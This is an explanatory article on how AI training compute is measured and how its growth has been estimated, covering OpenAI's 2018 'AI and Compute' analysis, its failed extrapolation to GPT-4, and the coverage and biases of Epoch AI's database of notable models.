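# The growth of training compute in frontier and notable AI models

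## What training compute measures and how its growth is expressed

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare the scale of models built decades apart on very different machines. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown about 5x per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing roughly 10,000-fold in total.

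### Models, tokens and training runs

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and predicts the next token. Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the predictions are useless. During a training run, computers feed the model a batch of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, calculate a small change to each parameter that would reduce the error, and make those changes. They then repeat the process with the next batch. GPT-3's training run processed 300 billion tokens.

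Developers call this stage pretraining and everything after it post-training. When *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, the usual second step was fine-tuning, meaning further training on thousands of examples of one task. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to favor whatever earned a reward. For years, pretraining used far more compute than post-training and was the main source of new abilities, so its compute was a reasonable approximation of the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, found that the link between pretraining compute and ability had weakened. Since reasoning models arrived in 2024, researchers have disagreed about which computation after pretraining to count.

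Training compute excludes inference, which is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. Inference does not change the model's parameters, but it can take up most of a company's machines. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) cites an NVIDIA estimate that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work, and a similar estimate from Amazon.

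The usual figures also exclude the work that came before the successful run. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a system. Small trial runs and failed attempts can add a lot to that, but as Patterson and colleagues point out, developers rarely if ever publish the full cost of developing a model. The definition is narrow mostly because outsiders can't find out the rest.

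### Why researchers count operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed. Some papers use "FLOPS" for the quantity and others for the speed, so readers often have to work out from the context which one a figure describes.

Older papers often reported GPU-days instead, the number of graphics chips (GPUs, the usual hardware for training) multiplied by the days they ran. GPU-days are easy to record but almost useless for comparing training runs from different years, because chips have become much faster. In Epoch AI's sample of published work, the typical chip of 2012 had a peak speed of 1.6 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. By 2021, the typical peak was 65 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 366 trillion with shorter 16-bit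 numbers. A GPU-day in 2021 could therefore include about 40 to 230 times as many operations as one in 2012. Counting operations avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on the chip's speed.

FLOP counts depend on a few conventions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the rules for its database of models, counts 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally, although 16-bit operations are less precise and take fewer resources. It counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, while some authors count it as one, which halves their totals. Others report compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine running for a day at 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

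OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an influential 2018 analysis, argued that the compute used to train a single model is the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are, more so than the speed of the best chip or the size of the largest data centre. There is good experimental support for this. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models across a wide range of sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When compute was divided well between model size and data, loss fell smoothly, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, and the pattern held over a hundred-million-fold range.

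Compute is an input, so it measures effort more than results. Erben and colleagues note that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a 2020 model and a 2026 model trained with the same compute may differ greatly in capability. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

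### Two ways to count

The first method starts from the design of the model. For a dense language model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the rule is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The 6 is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, which turns input into a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then traces the error back through the network's layers, from last to first. At each layer, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which determines how to adjust them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass,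 so the backward pass adds 4.

Kaplan and colleagues set out this rule for language models, and Brown and colleagues applied it to GPT-3:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 314 followed by 21 zeros, using a parameter count of 174.6 billion rather than the rounded 175 billion. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes a third as many operations per token as training. GPT-3 would therefore have to process about 900 billion tokens in use before inference had taken as many operations as training.

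The rule omits attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to others in the same text. Attention takes more compute as the model handles longer text at once. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, it adds a fraction equal to the sequence length divided by 12 times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so attention adds about 1.4%. Training a model of the same width entirely on sequences of 131,072 tokens would take 89% more compute than the rule predicts. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) notes that in small models attention can take more compute than the parameter term.

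In a mixture-of-experts model, unlike a dense one, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so Epoch AI counts only the active parameters. The total parameter count can therefore be a poor guide to training compute. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but Patterson and colleagues put its training compute at 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's.

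The second method starts from the hardware:

**training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation**

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. Utilisation is always below 100%, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and because the work never divides perfectly among thousands of them. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that Google trained its dialogue model on 1,024 chips, each with a peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP/s, for 57.7 days at 56.5% utilisation. Converting the days to seconds and multiplying gives 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3.

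Utilisation is usually the least certain input, since few developers report it. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, but both LaMDA and GPT-3 fall outside that range. OpenAI told Patterson and colleagues that its chips averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP/s on GPT-3 against a peak of 125 trillion, a utilisation of just under 20%. An estimate based only on the chips and training time, assuming 40% utilisation, would have been about twice the actual total. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations from the model's design when it has enough information.

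The two methods agree well where the data allow a comparison. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, OpenAI estimated about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP by counting operations and about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP from the use of two graphics chips for five and a half days at an assumed 33% utilisation. This match is closer than one should normally expect, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of that size has little effect on a trend that covers many factors of ten. Since 2023 most leading developers have withheld the inputs to both formulas, so analysts have turned to less direct methods.

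### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithmic charts

Training GPT-3 took about 670,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet had eight years earlier. On a one-metre-tall chart with an evenly spaced scale from zero to GPT-3, AlexNet would sit less than two thousandths of a millimetre above the bottom. Published charts of training compute therefore almost always use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. Growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line on this scale, and faster growth makes the line steeper.

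On a logarithmic chart, two points that look close together can differ threefold in compute. Rounding the slope also hides differences in growth rate. In orders of magnitude per year, the natural unit for such a chart, slopes of 0.6 and 0.7 correspond to growth of 4x and 5x per year.

Doubling times express the same growth in another way. The conversion is:

**growth factor per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)**

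If compute doubles every six months, it grows 4x in a year. The table converts four rates that recur in the literature. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives the first two, for the periods before and after about 2010. The 5.2-month doubling time is Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models since 2020, and the 3.4-month doubling time is OpenAI's for 2012 to 2018.

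| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | about 1.5x | 0.18 | about 60x |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | about 1 million x |
| 5.2 months | about 5x | 0.70 | about 10 million x |
| 3.4 months | about 11.5x | 1.06 | about 40 billion x |

The slowest rate is roughly what hardware progress alone provides. Sevilla and colleagues matched it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5x per year since 2023. A developer who kept spending the same budget on newer machines would see training compute grow at about that pace. Growth of 4x or 5x per year requires more than hardware progress, and Epoch AI attributes most of the increase since 2010 to higher spending.

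Small differences between annual growth factors compound quickly. Growth of 5x per year yields 25% more compute than 4x growth after one year, and more than nine times as much after ten years (9.8 million times the starting level, compared with 1.05 million). Epoch AI gives its 5x figure a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x, and over a decade the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 58. A ten-year extrapolation is therefore likely to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude or two, even if the trend holds.

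Growth rates of 4x and 5x per year are much harder to tell apart over a few years. In 2024, Epoch AI projected from GPT-3 in May 2020 to the training compute of the largest model in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Growth of 4x per year implied about 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth of 5x implied about 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10^25, halfway between the two.

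## Training runs up to 2018 and OpenAI's first measurement of their growth

### From Theseus to LeNet

The oldest system with a compute figure in Epoch AI's database is Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built at Bell Laboratories in 1950. Theseus found its way through a maze by trial and error, while telephone relays under the floor stored the turn that had worked in each square. Epoch AI estimates that this learning took about 40 operations in total. None were floating-point operations in the modern sense, but for old systems Epoch AI counts whole-number arithmetic where that was the relevant kind.

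The table lists Theseus and five later systems, with Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| System | Year | What it learned | Machine | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus | 1950 | A route through a maze | Telephone relays | 40 |
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | To tell simple shapes apart | Purpose-built, with light sensors and motor-driven dials | 6.9 × 10^5 |
| NETtalk | 1987 | To pronounce English text | A minicomputer | 2.8 × 10^10 |
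| LeNet-5 | 1998 | To read handwritten digits | One processor of a server | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| SB-LM (Google) | 2007 | How often word sequences occur | 1,500 processors | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | To label photographs | Two graphics cards | 4.7 × 10^17 |

Training compute doubled about every 24 months from the perceptron, the first widely known artificial neural network, to NETtalk. It then rose a hundredfold in the eleven years from NETtalk to LeNet-5, doubling about every 21 months. Other entries in the database differ widely from this trend. The database lists a 1960 version of the perceptron at a thousand times the compute of the 1957 version, and TD-Gammon, a 1992 backgammon program, at six times that of LeNet-5.

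In 2019, OpenAI's researchers added about ten older systems to their 2018 analysis of training compute and found a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law. Many old papers omit details of the hardware, so the researchers aimed only to get the order of magnitude right for this period. They also found that the "AI winters", when interest and funding collapsed, had little effect on the compute that learning systems used.

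OpenAI's tentative explanation is that researchers were limited both in how much compute they could use and in how much they were willing to pay for. A typical experiment ran on one machine that the laboratory already owned, for as many days as the researchers were willing to wait. Those waiting times didn't grow exponentially, so compute grew only as fast as the machines improved. Google's 2007 language model was an exception. It was a table of counts rather than a neural network, and Google split the counting across 1,500 processors. This took half a million times as much compute as LeNet-5, and three times as much as AlexNet would use five years later. Much more compute was therefore available in 2007 than neural-network researchers were using.

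### Graphics chips and AlexNet

Graphics cards gave neural network researchers a cheap way to get more computing power. Manufacturers had designed the cards for video games, where they calculate the colours of millions of pixels at once. A neural network's arithmetic can be split into independent calculations in much the same way.

Researchers were training neural networks on GPUs before Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues trace the idea of using GPUs for machine learning to at least 2005, and the first image networks trained on them to 2006. By 2009 a Stanford team had used GPUs to train a network with 100 million parameters, and by 2010 other researchers had trained networks about as deep as AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues therefore date the start of the deep-learning era to 2010 rather than to AlexNet.

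AlexNet was important because it won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Programs had five guesses at the label of each photograph, and AlexNet missed the right label about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. According to OpenAI, AlexNet's training run consisted of 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs and took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. The run took about a third as much arithmetic as Google's 1,500 processors had done in 2007.

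Once a graduate student could do this with two cards, the obvious next step was to use more of them. OpenAI's account of the following years is mostly about how many chips a single run could keep busy:

- From 2012 to 2014, most notable results used one to eight GPUs and roughly 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.
- From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and roughly 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. Developers usually gave each chip a different share of the training examples, and beyond a certain number of chips this brought diminishing returns.
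- In 2016 and 2017, developers found methods that could occupy many more chips, and Google began using its own AI chips, called TPUs.

Google's Neural Architecture Search, from late 2016, is an example of such a method. It searched for the best design for an image-recognition network by training 12,800 candidates, each for 50 passes over 50,000 images. The candidates could be trained independently, so Google could run 800 GPUs in parallel for 28 days. The search used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 4,000 times as much as AlexNet's training.

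### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in October 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Before each move, the program ran its neural network on about 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network would have picked unaided. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The improved network played the next games, and the cycle repeated.

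More than 99% of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into self-play. According to the blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, the program played 4.9 million games in 72 hours. At about 200 moves per game and 1,600 continuations per move, that required about 1.6 trillion runs of the network. DeepMind adjusted the network's parameters on about 1.4 billion positions, each of which took three times as much compute as a run during play. The hardware for AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, was divided similarly. Epoch AI lists 5,064 chips, of which 5,000 generated games and 64 trained the network.

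DeepMind also trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which fits this longer run better. The estimate is about 24 times OpenAI's figure for Google's 2016 translation system, the largest language system in OpenAI's analysis. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was introduced in June 2017 with a training run that used about one twenty-thousandth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

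AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other systems for two reasons. Games of self-play don't depend on each other, so DeepMind could add chips almost without limit, and it had the money to do so. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimated that an outsider would have to spend about $35 million on computing to replicate the experiments. Carey thought that Google paid much less than the public price for its own chips, and put the cost at about $10 million. Either sum was exceptionally large for a single research project at the time.

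AlphaGo Zero used more compute than playing Go well requires, and its total reflects how much DeepMind was willing to use on a first attempt. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) described KataGo, a program that learned by the same general method and probably reached the level of a strong professional after a week on several dozen GPUs. Wu estimated that KataGo reached that level with about a fifth of the self-play needed by Leela Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero.

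Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero is 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times lower than OpenAI's, probably because it leaves out self-play. The parameter updates of the 40-day run alone come to almost exactly Epoch's figure. Counting self-play and leaving it out are both defensible. Analysts don't normally count the work of producing training data, such as writing the text that GPT-3 learned from, but here computers produced the data through self-play, as part of training. Compute rose about 12x per year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero if self-play is counted, and about 4x per year if it isn't.

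### "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), also known by its first heading, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, was the first widely read measurement of the trend, and it included compute used for self-play. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published it on 16 May 2018. They reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. They noted that a two-year doubling time would have produced only a 7x increase. The first version of the post had slightly different numbers, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quoted a day later. It gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and used an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law.

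The chart behind the claim shows 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Amodei and Hernandez picked fairly prominent results that had taken unusually large amounts of compute when they appeared and came with enough detail for an estimate. They counted operations where they could and otherwise estimated compute from the hardware, usually assuming 33% utilisation for GPUs. They confirmed most of the estimates with the systems' developers.

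For several systems they used both methods, and the results were close:

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chips and time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap is about 40%, but the estimates for some of the biggest systems are less reliable. The paper on Google's translation system described a smaller training run than the one behind the finished product, so OpenAI multiplied that run's compute by 32, the midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) of a plausible range from 10 to 100. OpenAI's published worked examples also don't include AlphaGo Zero, the system on which the 300,000-fold figure depends.

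The two headline numbers, a 300,000-fold increase and a 3.4-month doubling time, are consistent. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at that rate. AlexNet appeared at the end of September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in mid-October 2017, 60.6 months later. This agreement only checks the arithmetic, because both numbers come from the same data and AlphaGo Zero strongly affects both.

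Other data from the same years provide a better check, and they roughly agree with OpenAI's result. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to 31 systems released between AlexNet and AlphaZero and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Removing the seven largest systems lengthened it to 4.5 months. OpenAI's doubling time was therefore somewhat short for 2012 to 2017, but not far off.

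### Objections and caveats

The obvious problem was cost. Compute was growing about tenfold per year, but Carey assumed that the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion in five to six years. The larger sum was 1% of the US economy, the share the government spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. New chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected would extend the trend by only three or four years.

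Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, and stressed that it might end sooner. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction, since no private company could keep up with the trend for that long.

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, accepted the data but questioned the conclusions people drew from them. Many readers had taken the fast growth as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner, but Garfinkel pointed out that it could just as well mean they would arrive later. If compute had grown faster than anyone realised, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than people thought, and the growth would reach its limits earlier. He also noted that the data cover only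 the best-funded projects, and so may be a poor guide to the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

The choice of systems also affects the measured growth rate. A sample of systems that "used a lot of compute for their time" over-represents record-setters, and Sevilla and colleagues later cautioned against fitting trends to these because a few unusually large projects can dominate the result. The two most extreme projects in OpenAI's sample, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, were also the latest, and high points at the end of a short series make the fitted line steeper.

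Amodei and Hernandez wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit the efficiency of each one, and that past trends can't show how long growth will continue. They also listed important results that had needed little compute, including the transformer. But they thought the limits on growth were still distant. By OpenAI's estimate, the hardware behind the largest runs had cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

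### The trend tested against GPT-4

The trend did stop in the short term. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run by then would have used about 600 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues report that the researcher Alex Lyzhov found in 2021 that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much. The ratio is about 2 if OpenAI's own figure for AlphaGo Zero is used. Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because the trend failed long before costs reached Carey's ceilings. Sevilla and colleagues cite outside estimates of about $4.6 million for training GPT-3 and $35 million for AlphaGo Zero.

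By the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the gap was enormous. At 11.5x per year, compute would have grown about 540,000-fold in the 5.4 years since AlphaGo Zero:

1.6 × 10^23 × 11.5^5.4 ≈ 9 × 10^28 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of what OpenAI's trend predicted for March 2023. The trend would have reached GPT-4's level in October 2019. Under Carey's assumptions, the run predicted for March 2023 would have cost between about $75 billion and $600 billion.

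OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, and classes the estimate as speculative, meaning it could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. Even if the true figure were 31 times Epoch's estimate, the extrapolation would be more than 100 times too high.

Much of the forecast's error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero. Compute grew about 5.4x per year between AlexNet and GPT-4, and a straight line between the two on a logarithmic chart passes through roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about 70 times that much, so a forecast that starts from it begins about 70 times too high. Assuming growth of 11.5x rather than 5.4x per year adds a further factor of about 60. This second error is also partly due to AlphaGo Zero, which raised the growth rate OpenAI measured.

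The 3.4-month figure nevertheless remained in use for years, and other researchers based projections on it. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues analyzed about ten times as much data and found that the doubling time since 2010 had been closer to six months. They also found that many earlier analyses had overestimated the pace by roughly a factor of two.

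## The databases of notable models and what they include

### From a spreadsheet to 3,700 models

OpenAI's 2018 measurement used only 15 systems, few enough for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero to distort the result. The larger samples that replaced it originated in a shared spreadsheet. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, Jaime Sevilla wrote that he and Pablo Villalobos were compiling a "rough dataset" of parameter counts, and asked for volunteers who could spend an hour a week on it. They aimed for one system per year from 2000 to 2020 in each main field of AI. According to Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, the collection had 139 systems by 2021, and its compilers believed it was the largest public dataset of its kind. They started with parameter counts partly because papers usually report them or describe the model well enough to calculate them.

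Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 systems in their 2022 study, and that dataset grew into the database that Epoch AI, a nonprofit, maintains today. According to the *Epoch Database Guide*, Epoch AI for a time took submissions from outsiders and paid people who spotted missing systems. Now an automated web search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others from news reports, benchmarks and literature reviews.

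In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 3,731 models and had compute figures for 1,429 of them, or 38%. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), put the database at 900 models in March 2025. Six months later, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put it at over 3,000. Most of this increase came from a change in what was counted. The 900 were all notable models, and the database still had only 1,128 of those in November 2026. The number of notable models released since 2010 that have a compute estimate is a better measure of how the evidence has grown. Epoch AI had 98 of these in 2022 and 333 in May 2024.

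### What makes a model notable

Every model in the database must meet three basic conditions: it learns, it was trained, and reliable documents show that it existed. The database therefore includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, but not equally historic theoretical work on neural learning.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the current rulebook, then marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

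- The work that introduced it has more than 5,000 citations.
- It was the best existing model at a task of genuine interest, normally as shown by a recognised benchmark. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue.
- It has more than a million monthly users.
- It marked a significant advance in the history of AI, even if other methods performed better at the time.
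- Its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be as notable as the models above, for example because it offers the best performance for its cost on an important task.

Two of these rules are recent. In May 2024 the citation threshold was 1,000 and there was no cost criterion. Epoch AI had added the cost criterion by October 2024. It later raised the citation threshold to 5,000, although the database's public page, *AI Models*, still listed 1,000 in July 2026.

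Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, qualifies as notable in four ways: citations, use, historical significance and cost. It has 16,911 citations, more than three times the current threshold. It only narrowly meets the cost criterion, at about $1.1 million. The most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which puts the 1% threshold at $2 million or more, so a model that cost the same today would not meet it. Epoch AI does not credit Llama 2-70B with state-of-the-art performance. Meta claimed only that its chat models beat other open-source ones on most of the benchmarks it tried.

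### What an entry records

The table shows part of the entry for Llama 2-70B, one of the best-documented recent models, and how often Epoch AI has been able to fill in each field for other models.

| Field | Llama 2-70B | Entries with this field filled |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 64% |
| Passes through the training data | 1 | 22% |
| Chip type | NVIDIA A100 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 23% |
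| Training time | 1,728 hours (72 days) | 15% |
| Utilisation | 42% | 2% |
| Training compute | 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 38% |
| Compute cost (2023 dollars) | $1.1 million | 6% |
| Confidence grade | Confident | 95% |

An entry also links to its main source and has notes that explain the estimates. For Llama 2-70B, the notes contain two calculations. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours, which at an assumed utilisation of 40% gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying 6 by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The recorded figure lies about midway between the two. The 42% utilisation in the table equals the recorded compute divided by the chips' peak capacity over those hours, so it is not separate evidence for the estimate.

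Epoch AI's confidence grades represent 90% confidence intervals, which extend by a factor of 3 in either direction for a "Confident" value, 10 for a "Likely" one and 31 for a "Speculative" one. A small gap in the documentation can lower the grade. For example, MedBERT's developers reported that they trained the medical language model on one GPU for a week, but not which number format they used. The format alone could change the compute by a factor of four, so such an estimate may only rate as "Likely".

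Each entry has a single grade, which describes the least certain of its compute, parameters and dataset size. Compute is usually the least certain of the three, but the grade can still make a compute figure look less certain than it is. The two calculations for Llama 2-70B, for example, differ by only 9%. Before June 2024, Epoch AI assigned grades more loosely, according to how many assumptions an estimate needed.

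### The four sets

Researchers rarely fit a trend to the whole database. They choose one of its subsets, and the choice affects the answer.

| Set | Rule | Models in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Meets the three basic conditions | 3,731 |
| Notable | Also meets at least one notability criterion | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | Used, or may have used, at least 10^23 FLOP | 521 |
| Frontier | Among the top 10 by training compute at release | 138 |

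The full set includes models that Epoch AI collected for other projects, such as its work on AI for biology, so its average partly reflects what Epoch AI was studying. The large-scale set has a fixed minimum of training compute. GPT-3 exceeded that minimum in 2020, and the largest runs are now far above it. A trend fitted to this set would be too flat, because the minimum excludes the small models that dominate the early years. The notable and frontier sets have no fixed minimum, and most published growth rates come from one of them.

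Epoch AI's overview defines the frontier set as the top 10, while its guide to the database's fields still defines it as the top 5. The cut-off has little effect on estimates of long-run growth. In 2024, Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 and found growth of 5.2x to 5.4x per year.

The large-scale set includes many models that are not in the notable set. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. As frontier models grow, models of a given size become ordinary and stop qualifying as notable.

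### Gaps in the record and their effect on growth

Gaps in a database bias the measured growth rate only if the resulting error changes over time. If the average training compute of recorded models were three times too high in every year, the trend line would be higher but have the same slope. If the error instead grew steadily from zero in 2010 to a factor of three by May 2024, Epoch AI's estimate of 4.1x per year for notable models over that period would overstate a true rate of 3.8x. If the same error built up over two years, a true rate of 2.3x per year would look like 4x. Coverage problems are therefore unlikely to distort the long-run trend much, but they can distort estimates of growth over the last year or two.

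For notable models, most of the likely biases make recent growth look too fast. The clearest example is the citation criterion. A cheap but influential university model may need years to collect 5,000 citations, while an expensive model from a large company can qualify at once through its cost or number of users. The database therefore lacks some recent small models that will be added later. The cost criterion adds to the bias because training cost is nearly the same quantity as the training compute that the trend is meant to measure. AlexNet's developers needed only two gaming cards, and few training runs in the early 2010s cost anything near $1 million, so this criterion mostly adds large models from recent years.

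The recent record can change between editions of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*. The 2025 edition used a copy of Epoch AI's database from March 2025, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used one from February 2026.

| Year of release | Notable models, 2025 edition | Notable models, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 |

In the 2025 edition, the number of notable models fell by 42% from 2023 to 2024, and Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches might explain the fall. Eleven months later, the revised fall for the same period was 18%, because most of the original decline came from models that had not yet been added. The 2026 edition reports another fall, from 98 models to 95, which late entries could easily reverse. Late entries can't explain why the count for 2018 dropped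 by 14, but the higher citation threshold might.

Missing models are most likely to come from universities and China. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 87 came from industry and one from academia. Much of this gap is real, since few universities can pay for large training runs. But the 2025 edition listed no academic models for 2024, and Stanford HAI warned readers not to take that zero literally, because academic work takes longer to gain recognition. It also warned that Epoch AI may overlook models from countries that get less coverage. The 2026 edition lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. Chinese models have generally used less compute than American ones, so any missing ones probably used less compute than average, and leaving them out raises the recent average. This would exaggerate growth only if the effect of the omissions has increased over time,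 which is plausible because China's share of large-scale models has been rising.

These omissions have little effect on the frontier set, because leaving out a small model doesn't change it. Growth at the frontier would look too slow if the largest models were missing. Epoch AI can list only publicly known models, so it would miss a developer's best model if that model were kept for internal use. In 2025, it thought the largest models at any given time were likely to be public. Lengthening delays before release would also flatten the measured trend, though a constant delay would only shift every point later by the same amount. Very large image and video models are also easy to miss. According to Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, these fields have no standard benchmarks that would reveal such models, so staff had to examine the leading services one by one.

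Trend lines for training compute include only models with a compute estimate. Of the 70 notable models from 2023 that involved a new training run, only 44 had one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold the details of several of their largest models. Leaving these out could make growth look too slow, so Epoch AI makes speculative estimates for some of them, with large uncertainty. Missing estimates for older models may have the same effect. Since 2010, the number of notable models with an estimate has risen 18% per year and the total number 12% per year, so older models are more likely to lack one. If the older models without estimates were mostly small, the trend line starts too high.

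The database's coverage before 2010 is too thin to judge how typical its models are. In June 2026 it had only 215 models from those years, mostly ones that later researchers found important enough to mention in textbooks and reviews. Nobody knows whether these models used more or less compute than others from the same period.

### How other publications reuse the data

Many publications report the growth of training compute, but most get their figures from Epoch AI. Stanford HAI's reports credit Epoch AI as the source of their charts on notable models, and the 2026 edition cautions that the dataset is not a census. The 2025 edition says that the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months, while Epoch AI's own page in September 2025 said about every six. These figures are not independent measurements, because both come from Epoch AI's database.

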